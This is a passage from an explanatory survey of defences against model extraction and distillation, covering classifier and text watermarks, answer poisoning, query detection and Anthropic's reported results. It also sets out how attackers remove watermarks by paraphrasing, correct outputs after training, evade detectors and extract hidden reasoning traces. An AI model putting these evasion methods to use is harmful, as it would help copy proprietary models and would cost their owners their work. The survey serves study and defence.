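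A second risk is that unmarked models may give the marked answer by mistake when the mark is close to the task. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, unmarked CIFAR-10 networks gave the answer that the entangled mark assigns to its triggers 17.53 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. An owner who sent 100 triggers and compared the result with chance would need only 16 matches for 95 percent confidence, and an average unmarked network would produce 17 or 18. The owner therefore has to measure the background rate on unmarked models, as Jia and colleagues did when they reported their success rates. Mixed pictures did much better, since unmarked networks labelled the car-and-aeroplane triggers as birds less than 1 percent of the time.

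Attackers also have a reason to correct the victim's mistakes, which copies already reproduce much less often than its right answers. An attacker who has correct labels for some pictures can train on those as well as on the victim's outputs. *T2S* trained smaller networks on both the victim's scores and the true labels. The mark's success rate was 73.87 percent on CIFAR-10 and 80.67 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 99.87 and 95.42 percent for copies trained on the scores alone. The smaller networks had a different architecture, which may explain part of the drop, but on CIFAR-10 they were slightly more accurate than the victim even though the mark failed about a quarter of the time.

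## Can marked answers reveal a model trained on them?

An attacker can train a copy without sending the owner's triggers, but still has to collect the model's answers. Several teams have therefore put the mark there. TwinMark marks a classifier's scores. Other methods mark the label or text that a customer receives, so the mark stays in the training data even when a vendor resells that data.

### Changing a few of a classifier's answers

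Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) proposed DAWN, a system that gives wrong answers to a small, secret share of queries. It sits between the customer and a finished classifier, which needs no retraining. For each query, DAWN computes a keyed hash, a number that looks random but can be recomputed by anyone with the secret key. If the first half of the number falls below a threshold, DAWN uses the second half to shuffle the highest confidence scores so that another class ranks first. The same picture always gets the same answer, whoever sends it, so repeating a query does not reveal whether its answer was changed. The owner keeps a list of each customer's changed answers and publishes a dated commitment to it.

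These marks reach the copy because each trigger is one of the attacker's own queries, so its wrong label is in the copy's training data. A large network can easily memorise a hundred or so arbitrary labels, as the networks of Adi and colleagues did with their abstract images.

The owner can use the binomial formula for chance matches to calculate how many answers to change. Szyller and colleagues require the copy to repeat more than half of the changed answers. They also want less than one chance in $2^{64}$ of a false match, even after checking a suspect model against the lists of a million customers. This takes 109 changed answers with 10 classes, 47 with 43 classes, and 27 with 256 classes. The table shows the results when the team copied six protected classifiers.

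| Victim | Changed answers, out of all queries | Copy's accuracy without / with DAWN | Changed answers repeated by the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 109 of 25,600 | 95% / 78.93% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 47 of 25,520 | 61.00% / 61.43% | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 109 of 160,000 | 60.03% / 60.95% | 71.17% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 | 47 of 100,000 | 97.43% / 97.72% | 100% |
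| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 109 of 100,000 | 88.27% / 88.41% | 100% |
| Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object), ResNet-34 | 27 of 100,000 | 72.74% / 71.98% | 93.54% |

All six copies passed the test. DAWN can't distinguish honest customers from attackers, so it gives both the same share of wrong answers. That share was at most 0.43 percent, which may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but probably not for diagnosing skin diseases.

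The method assumes that the attacker does not know the right answer. This is plausible for attackers who send unrelated photographs, as in the three ResNet-34 tests, since a photograph of a sofa has no correct traffic-sign label. An attacker who sends photographs of real traffic signs could spot some of the wrong labels.

An attacker with plenty of suitable pictures can also remove the mark by training a second copy on the first copy's answers. Szyller and colleagues found that this could work without loss of accuracy. The changed answers are isolated exceptions in the first copy, much like responses to unrelated triggers, and they disappear from the second copy for the same reason.

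If an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, the changed answers stay the same, but each account's list of them gets shorter. The owner then has to change more answers to prove anything about a single account. For the Caltech-256 classifier, the team calculates that the owner could cover 35 cooperating accounts while losing less than one percent of accuracy. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts. An owner would have to link the accounts by other means and then pool their lists.

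### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model can carry a mark without giving wrong answers, because it often has several good ways to continue a sentence. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* Before the model picks each token, a keyed hash of the previous few tokens divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The owner adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often.

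If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is green, a boost of $\delta=2$ raises the probability of "large" from 50 to 88 percent. But if a red token has a probability of 99.9 percent, the same boost leaves the green alternative below 1 percent. The watermark therefore appears mainly where the model has a real choice between tokens, so text like a multiplication table carries little of it.

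To test a text, the owner recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ the number of green ones and $\gamma$ the share of the vocabulary that is green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With 200 tokens and $\gamma=0.5$, an unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens. If a text has 128, then $z=28/7.07$, or 3.96, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.00004.

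A longer text can reveal a much weaker preference. If 53 percent of the tokens are green, $z$ is only 0.85 for 200 tokens but 8.5 for 20,000, a score that unmarked text would reach by chance with a probability of about $10^{-17}$. This matters for copies because they usually inherit a weaker mark, but the owner can request as much text from them as they want.

### Why the preference passes to a student

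In 2024, Tom Sander and co-workers showed that models trained on watermarked text pick up the watermark, a property they called radioactivity. Pan and colleagues reported p-values below $10^{-30}$ even when the owner tested the student on prompts outside its training data.

DAWN's marks are exceptions that the copy has to memorise one by one, but a text watermark follows a rule. If the list depends only on the preceding token, the watermark favours the same continuations after every "the", so the student sees this preference repeatedly. Pan and colleagues examined how training changed a student's predictions of what follows 1,000 different passages, all ending in "the". The changes due to the watermark were similar across passages, while those due to the teacher's knowledge varied with the passage's subject.

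The student learns the preference less well when the preference depends on more of the preceding text, because each sequence of tokens then occurs less often in the training data. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-7b on 200,000 questions and answers from a marked chatbot, then tested the student's writing a million tokens at a time. They compared the green lists with SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark used in the Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text draws many candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and picks one through knockout rounds decided by keyed random scores.

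| Preceding tokens that determine the preference | p-value, green lists | p-value, SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below $10^{-25{,}000}$ | below $10^{-4{,}000}$ |
| 1 | below $10^{-2{,}500}$ | below $10^{-800}$ |
| 2 | $1.7\times10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

With three preceding tokens, neither mark was detectable in the student's writing.

### Why the test must skip repeated contexts

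The formula for $z$ treats every token as a separate coin toss, but the key always gives the same result for the same context and token. Suppose a student model writes "on the other hand" 100 times, and the token "hand" happens to be green after "the other". The owner then counts 100 green tokens when 50 would be expected by chance, so $z$ is 10, although there was only one coin toss. A model that was never trained on the marked answers but often repeated one phrase would fail this test half the time. The owner must therefore count each combination of context and token only once.

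A second kind of repetition matters when the owner tests a student by showing it marked text and asking for the next token. Language models readily repeat phrases from the text they are given, so if a marked phrase has already appeared, even a model that has never trained on marked text may continue it with the green token. To avoid this, the owner scores each context only the first time it occurs in a passage.

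### TextSeal and the reasoning traces

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, applied both precautions when they tested whether watermarks survive distillation from reasoning traces, the kind of material that the accused Chinese labs were after. The team works at Meta, and TextSeal is its own watermark, published in May. It builds on an older method called Gumbel-Max, which gives every token $v$ a keyed random number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest value of

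$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and their keyed numbers are 0.5 and 0.8. The values are then 0.32 and 0.57, so the less likely token wins. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The owner detects the mark by checking whether the chosen tokens have unusually high keyed numbers.

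With one fixed key, however, Gumbel-Max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and it can get stuck in loops. TextSeal chooses between two keys at random for each token, using the second 10 percent of the time by default.

For the distillation test, a 14-billion-parameter teacher model solved 5,000 mathematics problems under each of three watermarks and once without a watermark. The watermarks' token preferences depended on the three preceding tokens. The team discarded traces with wrong answers, loops or missing parts, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student model on the rest. It then fed the training traces back to the student, recorded its top prediction at each position, and scored these predictions with the watermark key.

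| Watermark | Traces kept | Student's score on school mathematics problems | p-value of the inherited mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | $2.9\times10^{-14}$ |
| Gumbel-Max | 1,991 | 78.8% | $1.6\times10^{-25}$ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | $1.5\times10^{-36}$ |

All three marks passed to the student. The student had scored 64.5 percent before training. TextSeal led partly because it had more training data, since Gumbel-Max lost many traces to loops. When every student had the same number of traces, Gumbel-Max left the stronger mark. The TextSeal test, unlike the other two, also gives more weight to positions where the model had a real choice.

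Pan and colleagues found no sign of the watermark when it depended on three preceding tokens, but they tested text the student wrote by itself, where the exact contexts from the training data seldom recur. Sander and colleagues returned to the training traces and tested the student in the contexts where it had learned the preference. This makes the test much more sensitive, but the owner needs to know, or guess well, which answers the student trained on, and needs the student's prediction at every position. The owner can get those predictions if the suspect company publishes its weights, but not from an ordinary chat service.

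The mark has little effect on answer quality. Across 12 benchmarks, a model with 27 billion weights averaged 70.6 percent both with and without the mark at one temperature setting. At a higher setting, it averaged 69.1 percent with the mark and 69.3 percent without it. Its programming scores were about two points lower with the mark, but further runs with other keys and random seeds suggest that this was noise. In 6,000 comparisons of answers from another model, raters preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no clear preference in the rest.

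### Choosing changes by their effect on the student

An owner who can only read a suspect chatbot's answers needs a mark that shows up in new text. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) try to create one by favouring the tokens from which a student model would learn most about the green lists. The idea resembles the rehearsal in *T2S*, but the owner doesn't have to train a simulated copy.

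The owner runs a small public model, the proxy, next to the teacher. Let $q_t$ be the proxy's probability for token $t$, and $L$ the total probability it gives to green tokens. The change to the teacher's logit for $t$ is a constant times

$$\Delta_t=q_t\,(g_t-L)$$

where $g_t$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. This is the rate at which $L$ rises when the proxy's logit for $t$ rises. It estimates how much training on that token would increase the student's preference for green, on the assumption that training on a token mainly affects its own logit. The assumption holds exactly if only the proxy's last layer can change.

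Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a red one 0.3. Then $L$ is 0.7, and the three changes are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. The ordinary method would raise both green tokens equally, but the new one raises the likely green token six times as much as the unlikely one, which should also do less damage to the text.

In the test on school mathematics, a teacher with 7 billion weights answered 7,473 problems, and a student with 3 billion weights trained on the answers. The team then measured how often the student chose green tokens in distinct new contexts. At equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with the new method and 0.09 with ordinary green lists. In a further test, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the owner saw only the student's answers. Over 100 trials, the new method identified 55 percent of the marked students without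 flagging any of 100 unmarked ones. Green lists identified 24 percent of the marked students.

These figures look feeble beside TextSeal's $10^{-36}$, but the tests are very different. Xu and colleagues used new text and a cautious formula for the p-value:

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of contexts and $g$ is the share of green tokens. With 10,000 contexts and 51.5 percent green tokens, this gives a p-value of 0.011, while the $z$ test would give about 0.001. When the team tested students on the students' own training data, both marks were far easier to detect, and the new method lost its advantage if the student and proxy came from different model families.

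Strengthening the mark lowered the teacher's accuracy from around 80 percent to 60 and then 40, and added mistakes and repetition to its answers. At the 55 percent detection rate, the teacher's accuracy was 67 percent. Few companies would accept that loss for every customer. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only traffic that already looks like extraction, but any unmarked answers in the student's training data weaken the mark, so the owner would have to recognise the attacker early.

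### Removing the mark from text or student

The studies of TextSeal and Antidistillation Fingerprinting assume that no one tries to remove the mark. Pan and colleagues tested several ways of removing watermarks that depend on at most two preceding tokens. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training removed the weaker marks and greatly reduced the strongest ones. Paraphrasing guided by an estimate of the secret preferences removed all of them. Both methods usually made the student worse, because the paraphrased answers were worse than the originals.

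A correction applied after training also removed the marks from the student's output, with little or no loss in ability. This is the most serious result for owners, because the attacker keeps nearly all the benefit of training on the teacher's answers. The correction doesn't change the student's weights, though, so it would help a company that runs a closed service more than one that publishes its model. Pan and colleagues tested only new text, so it is unknown whether a test on the original training traces would still find evidence of the marks.

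An attacker may weaken watermarks without trying to, by training on answers from several companies' models at once, as the US agencies say Chinese labs have done. In the same experiments, each watermark became harder to detect as the number of teacher models with different keys grew, while the student model's performance stayed about the same.

### A mark has to repeat itself to be learned

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) shows what an owner gives up for a mark that can't be found in the answers. The paper studies robot-control models, which turn camera pictures and an instruction into motor commands. Such a model starts each short series of movements from a list of random numbers. The owner replaces some of these lists with others computed from a secret key, which have exactly the same distribution and change with every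 episode. The owner can later estimate from the robot's movements which list the model started from.

The watermark works well if a dishonest partner resells the original service. With 16 recorded runs, the owner recognised the service every time at a false-alarm rate of one percent. But when the team trained new models (students) on the marked movements and ran them with their own random numbers, the mark was almost undetectable. The probability that a run by a student of the marked model scored higher than one by a student of an unmarked model, known as the AUC, was 0.504 for one kind of robot model and 0.508 for the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

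The result fits the earlier argument about identical answers. The keyed numbers change each time, so they don't consistently favor any movement in a given situation, and over many episodes the movements look just like those of an unmarked model.

Gumbel-Max also preserves the model's probabilities on average, yet its mark passes to students. That average is taken over all possible keys, but the owner uses only one. Under that key, the same three tokens always favour the same continuation.

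Liu and colleagues confirmed the role of repetition by building a cruder mark for comparison. They made a table of 20, 80 or 160 small fixed shifts and used the robot's current state to choose which one to add to the random numbers, so the same state always produced the same shift. Students inherited this mark, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.87. However, the random numbers no longer had exactly the right distribution, so an attacker could in principle notice the mark. With such a small table, the owner also lost the huge supply of keys that had allowed a separate key for each customer and made a forged match unlikely.

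## Which defences make copying harder or less useful?

A watermark helps the owner only after someone has copied the model. Owners also try to prevent good copies. They can return less information with each answer, alter the answers so that they make poor training data, watch for suspicious patterns of queries, or make queries more expensive. All these measures affect honest customers too, so a defence is worth having only if it hinders attackers more than it burdens everyone else.

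### Returning less with each answer

The mildest defence is to round the confidence scores, which adds an error to every equation the attacker solves. If the service rounds to one decimal for the earlier logistic model, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the same three queries return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The attacker then gets weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41. These values are clearly wrong, but the copy still agrees with the original on most inputs, because the original's label flips along the line $x_2=2x_1+0.5$ and the copy's along $x_2=2.21x_1+0.5$.

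Returning only the top label, called a hard label, is the most extreme form of rounding. It rules out simple equation solving and greatly weakens copies trained on unrelated photographs, but it weakens copies trained on suitable photographs much less. Zhao and colleagues tested coarse rounding, hard labels, random noise at two strengths and several other defences in their benchmark of graph networks. They concluded that copying is easy with a medium number of queries and that most defences do not change this.

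Honest customers lose information as well. A doctor who gets "melanoma" from a skin-disease classifier would want to know whether the model's confidence was 51 or 99 percent. The owner may also lose a watermark, since the mark that TwinMark puts into a classifier's logits reaches a copy only if the classifier returns full scores.

Language-model companies have mostly restricted access to the reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full trace and return a summary of it with the final answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that a student model trained on full traces solved 80.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent, or 43 fewer problems. Working out how much the second student learned from the summaries would also require its score before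 training.

A small model can learn a great deal from reasoning summaries. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its score rose from 3 to 28 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 7 to 48 percent on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. They also measured what the summaries added, using an open model as the teacher. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised the AppWorld score from 7 to 18 percent, and training on actions with short summaries raised it to 35 percent. Withholding the summaries as well as the full reasoning would therefore have removed about 60 percent of the 28-point gain.

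The advantage of full traces may also shrink later in training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics with a 3-billion-weight student in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Right after distillation, the student did worse when trained on material derived from summaries than when trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, which a serious developer would probably add anyway, the gap had essentially disappeared on the harder problems. The team got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

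OpenAI got a different result in its own test on coding and defensive security. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact traces stayed ahead of students trained on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. Both findings could be right. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check an answer at once. A long coding task gives a weak student few successes to learn from, so detailed guidance may stay useful for longer. The results may also differ because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning.

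Withholding a reasoning trace is no use if users can get the model to reveal it. OpenAI therefore tests how often attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeed. O’Shei reports success rates of 54.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's post *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes this protection as one of several layers, which also include detecting coordinated campaigns.

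O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, because the first sign that an automated process is going wrong is often in the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues mention a side benefit of summaries, which reportedly keep models from leaking secrets such as memorised passwords.

A provider can also leave out only so much of an answer. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does someone who wants to train a model on proofs. Javaheri and colleagues argue that defences applied to single answers therefore probably can't prevent distillation without making the product worse. They make an exception for narrow, dangerous subjects. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and reportedly blocked a rival's attempt to distil its skills in that field. The safeguards also withhold those answers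 from honest security researchers.

### Altering answers to spoil the training

An owner can deliberately return slightly wrong confidence scores instead of withholding them. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2020), Orekondy and colleagues chose the errors so that training on the scores would push a copy's weights in an unhelpful direction. In *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), Mazeika, Li and Forsyth introduced gradient redirection, a faster way to choose the errors.

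When the copy is trained with cross-entropy, each class contributes separately to a training step, in proportion to its score. The owner can therefore use a stand-in for the copy to estimate each class's effect. Suppose the scores are 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.01 for "truck". A full unit of score on "cat" would help the copy by 1, a unit on "dog" would have no effect, and a unit on "truck" would harm it by 2. The unaltered scores then help the copy by 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88. If the owner is willing to move 0.10 of the score, the best move is from "cat" to "truck", which changes the scores to 0.80, 0.09 and 0.11 and reduces the help to 0.58. The top class is still "cat", but the copy gains about a third less from the answer.

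Altering the model's scores misleads customers who rely on them. If the owner keeps the top class correct, an attacker can still learn whatever that class alone reveals.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the reasoning traces of language models in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method makes the teacher more likely to sample tokens that would harm a student trained on them.

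As in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a small public model, the proxy, stands in for the unknown student. Let $w$ be the proxy's weights and $q_v(w)$ its probability for the next token $v$. Let $\ell(w)$ be its loss on a set of test problems, which is high when the proxy does badly. If the proxy trained on token $v$, its weights would take a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that makes $v$ more likely. The loss would change by

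$$\Delta(v)=\ell\big(w+\eta\,\nabla\log q_v(w)\big)-\ell(w)$$

A positive value means that learning this token makes the proxy worse at the problems. The owner wants tokens with a high $\Delta$ that the teacher also finds likely, and so draws the next token with probability

$$\tilde p_v\;\propto\;p_v^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$$

Here $p_v$ is the teacher's own probability for the token, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda=0$ the teacher answers normally.

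Computing $\Delta$ directly would take a training step and a full round of test problems for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. For small steps, though, it is nearly a product of two gradients:

$$\frac{\Delta(v)}{\eta}\approx g\cdot\nabla\log q_v(w),\qquad g=\nabla\ell(w)$$

This product can be read in two ways. It is the rate at which the loss rises when the proxy learns $v$. It is also the rate at which $\log q_v$ rises when the weights move along $g$, the direction that makes the proxy worse fastest. The second reading is much cheaper to compute, with a small number $h$:

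$$\hat\Delta(v)=\frac{\log q_v(w+hg)-\log q_v(w)}{h}$$

The owner calculates $g$ once and stores a second proxy with the weights $w+hg$, a slightly spoiled version of the first. At each position, both proxies compute token probabilities, and a token gets a bonus if the spoiled proxy gives it a higher probability than the first does. The factor $\eta$ is absorbed into $\lambda$.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both at 1, the first token gets $0.6e^{-0.5}$, or 0.364, and the second gets $0.4e^{0.5}$, or 0.659. After rescaling, the second token's probability has risen from 40 to 64 percent. If the teacher had given the first token a probability of 99 percent, the second would have risen only from 1 to about 3 percent. As with a text watermark, most of the change falls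 where more than one token has a substantial probability.

In the main test, the teacher had 7 billion weights, and the proxy and the student came from different model families. The teacher still solved 70 percent of the problems, while students trained on its answers did worse than they had before training. Simply making the teacher's choice of tokens more random had the same effect on students only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

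### How well does answer poisoning hold up?

These results assume an attacker who trains once on the answers as they arrive. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, kept the same models and problems and changed only the attacker. Under the original assumptions, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. When the attacker could make more queries, the student's loss shrank to a few percent at the weaker settings. At the stronger settings, the student recovered almost fully with no more queries than an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the degraded service. Libon and colleagues warn that an owner who trusts the original figure may be worse off than one with no defence, because that trust can discourage the search for a better defence.

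Other tests had similar results. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that students that made better use of the same poisoned traces scored roughly 50 percent higher than in the usual evaluation. Javaheri and colleagues then tried three strengths of poisoning, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After reinforcement learning, students of the two less damaged teachers did almost as well as a student trained on clean traces, and better than one that had never learned from a teacher. Only the strongest poisoning had a lasting effect. No company could sell a model that had lost 86 percent of its accuracy, and even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much.

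Accuracy scores also understate the harm to honest customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example of a poisoned model that correctly answers an English question but switches to another language while reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman, 2026) describes broken syntax and long repetitions. Such flaws erode customers' trust and reveal to attackers that a defence is in place. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) finds that stronger protection usually makes the answers less accurate and the language less natural.

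Allouah and colleagues offer a theory of why this trade-off is so stubborn. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value to a student of seeing output $y$ for the prompt $x$. If the owner may change the model's behaviour only by a limited amount, the best defence replaces the original probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ with

$$\pi'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

Outputs become rarer the more they would teach a student. Antidistillation sampling is an approximate case of this, and it uses the proxy's loss to measure how much an output would teach. The paper also proposes a measure that takes less compute. If a text is likely under the teacher but unlikely under a small proxy, it probably contains something that a student has yet to learn. A defence built on this measure took about 1.6 times the teacher's normal running time, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest existing method, and it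 left more readable traces. But customers are also paying for the difference between a strong model and a small one.

Newer designs are meant to avoid the conflict by leaving the answer unchanged. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace after the model has finished, so the model's accuracy is unaffected, and reports success against student models of up to 32 billion weights. Hartman and colleagues focus on the few sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, and report that this hindered four student models without lowering the teacher's performance. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the trace, and a paraphrasing program did not undo the damage to student models' performance on school mathematics.

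These encouraging results come from the people who designed the defences. As of September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested such a defence after reinforcement learning. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of several defences, tested only naive attackers, so it describes its figures as upper bounds on protection.

### Recognising extraction from the queries

An owner who can't make a model's answers useless for copying may still be able to detect who is collecting them. PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, was an early detector of extraction attacks on classifiers. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer in the same predicted class. Among natural pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Papernot and colleagues' attack makes new pictures by changing old ones in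 fixed steps, so many of the distances are nearly equal. PRADA raises an alarm when the distribution of a customer's distances differs too much from a bell curve.

Such a detector has little to go on if the attacker sends ordinary photographs of the right kind, the same queries that tend to leave an unrelated watermark behind. The difficulty doesn't come from PRADA's particular statistic. Let $D$ be the distribution of honest queries and $A$ that of the attacker's. For any detector,

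$$\Pr_{A}[\text{alarm}]-\Pr_{D}[\text{alarm}]\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(A,D)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If the attacker's queries follow the task distribution exactly, the distance is zero, and the detector flags honest customers at the same rate as attackers.

In practice the two distributions differ slightly, and the differences add up over many queries. For $n$ independent queries, the distance is at most $n$ times the distance for one. If the distance for one query is 0.0001, a detector that sees 100 queries can flag a share of attackers at most 1 percentage point higher than the share of honest customers it flags. With 100,000 queries, this bound no longer rules out reliable detection. An owner therefore has a much better chance of detecting an attack by examining a whole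 campaign's queries than a single account's.

Karchmer (2023) proved a stricter limit in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. The theorem concerns detectors that look only at the queries, run in reasonable time and let honest customers through. No such detector can stop every extraction attack on models as simple as small decision trees, provided that a standard cryptographic problem called learning parity with noise is as hard as researchers believe. The problem is to solve equations in zeros and ones when some of the stated results are wrong. Under that assumption, some sets of queries reveal the tree to the attacker but look honest to every efficient detector. The theorem does not show that real attackers use such queries, and it does not rule out detectors that use other evidence.

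Companies also use evidence that does not depend on what the questions were about. The DeepSeek accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic has built tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts and has tightened verification for educational, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters most often abused. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

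Account-level detection can catch copying that output restrictions don't prevent. DeepSeek, for instance, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which is useful for training another model by reinforcement learning. A grade is short and contains no reasoning to withhold, but thousands of similar grading requests form a pattern that can be detected.

Detecting copying across many queries is hard to do quickly, however. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that were banned. Javaheri and colleagues think, based on the published reports, that companies have mostly recognised campaigns in hindsight, but they still consider this kind of detection the most promising direction. It means that providers keep and compare more records of what honest customers do, and that a customer who shares a reseller with an attacker may lose access.

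### Making queries cost more

Quotas work well against attacks that need very many queries. At 10,000 queries a day, a data-free attack with 8 million queries would take 800 days. But an attacker with 45,000 suitable photographs would need less than five days, and collecting as many reasoning traces as *s1* used would take only a few hours. Quotas per account are even weaker when an attacker has many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and many honest customers must exceed that.

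Proof of work requires a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer, such as finding a number whose hash begins with a certain count of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected work. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), made the puzzle harder for customers whose queries revealed more about the model. In their tests, attackers needed up to 100 times as much computation, and ordinary customers at most twice as much. Like detection, the scheme is weak against attackers whose queries look ordinary, because those queries get easy puzzles. It would also do little to deter a company that already spends heavily on training its own models.

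A provider can also charge for requests that its filters block. Attackers then pay for failed attempts, but honest customers also pay when the filters block their requests by mistake.

According to CNAS, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the US government to identify, punish and deter foreign distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in April 2026.

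### Anthropic's figures from October 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for deployed defences. In its October report, the company wrote that early evidence pointed to a fall of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvested. A Reuters story, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), expresses the same range as a ratio, quoting the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to a Chinese news brief, 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026).

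Even with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, many of the blocked requests could come from honest customers if distillation is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller and the safeguards catch 95 percent of those. Out of a million requests, they would block 950 from distillers and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 999 from honest customers, so about half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers. The burden on customers would also differ if Anthropic counted accounts instead of requests.

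Anthropic acknowledges other drawbacks in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers. Claude's reasoning reaches developers as encrypted blocks, which their software sends back with the next message. On the newest models, the service now returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed. Legitimate software often makes such changes, for example to shorten a long conversation or add a tool halfway through, so some developers have to rewrite their programs. As a stopgap, they can let the service drop the affected reasoning, but the model may then produce significantly more output tokens, which customers pay for. Switching accounts mid-session also makes the next response slower and longer. However, leaving earlier messages unchanged lets the service reuse stored work more often, which lowers costs and response times.

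The reduction is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 units of data, all of which Anthropic detected, and now collect 25, of which it detects 5. The measured reduction would be 95 percent, but the real one would be 75 percent. The decline may also be temporary, or distillers may have moved to another company's models.

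Even an accurate count would measure only how much data was collected, not what a copy learns from it. Cutting the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September figures by 99 percent would still leave 1.9 million. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact and notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. A more informative test would train a student on whatever distillers can still collect. In Anthropic's SWE-bench comparison, which comes closest to this test, the student trained without any full traces still solved 71.8 percent of the problems.

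## What would prove that a suspect model is a copy?

To prove theft, a model's owner has to show that the match between their model and the suspect model is not due to chance, that the suspect model derives from theirs, and that nobody authorised the derivation.

Even a p-value of $10^{-50}$ in the binomial test only rules out chance as the explanation for a match. The accuser may have chosen inputs on which most models for the task give the same odd answer, or the two developers may have trained on similar data. A suspect model can also be derived from the accuser's innocently. Its developer may have fine-tuned an open model under its licence, or the model may have picked up a text watermark from marked answers that customers had posted online.

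### How an innocent model can fail the test

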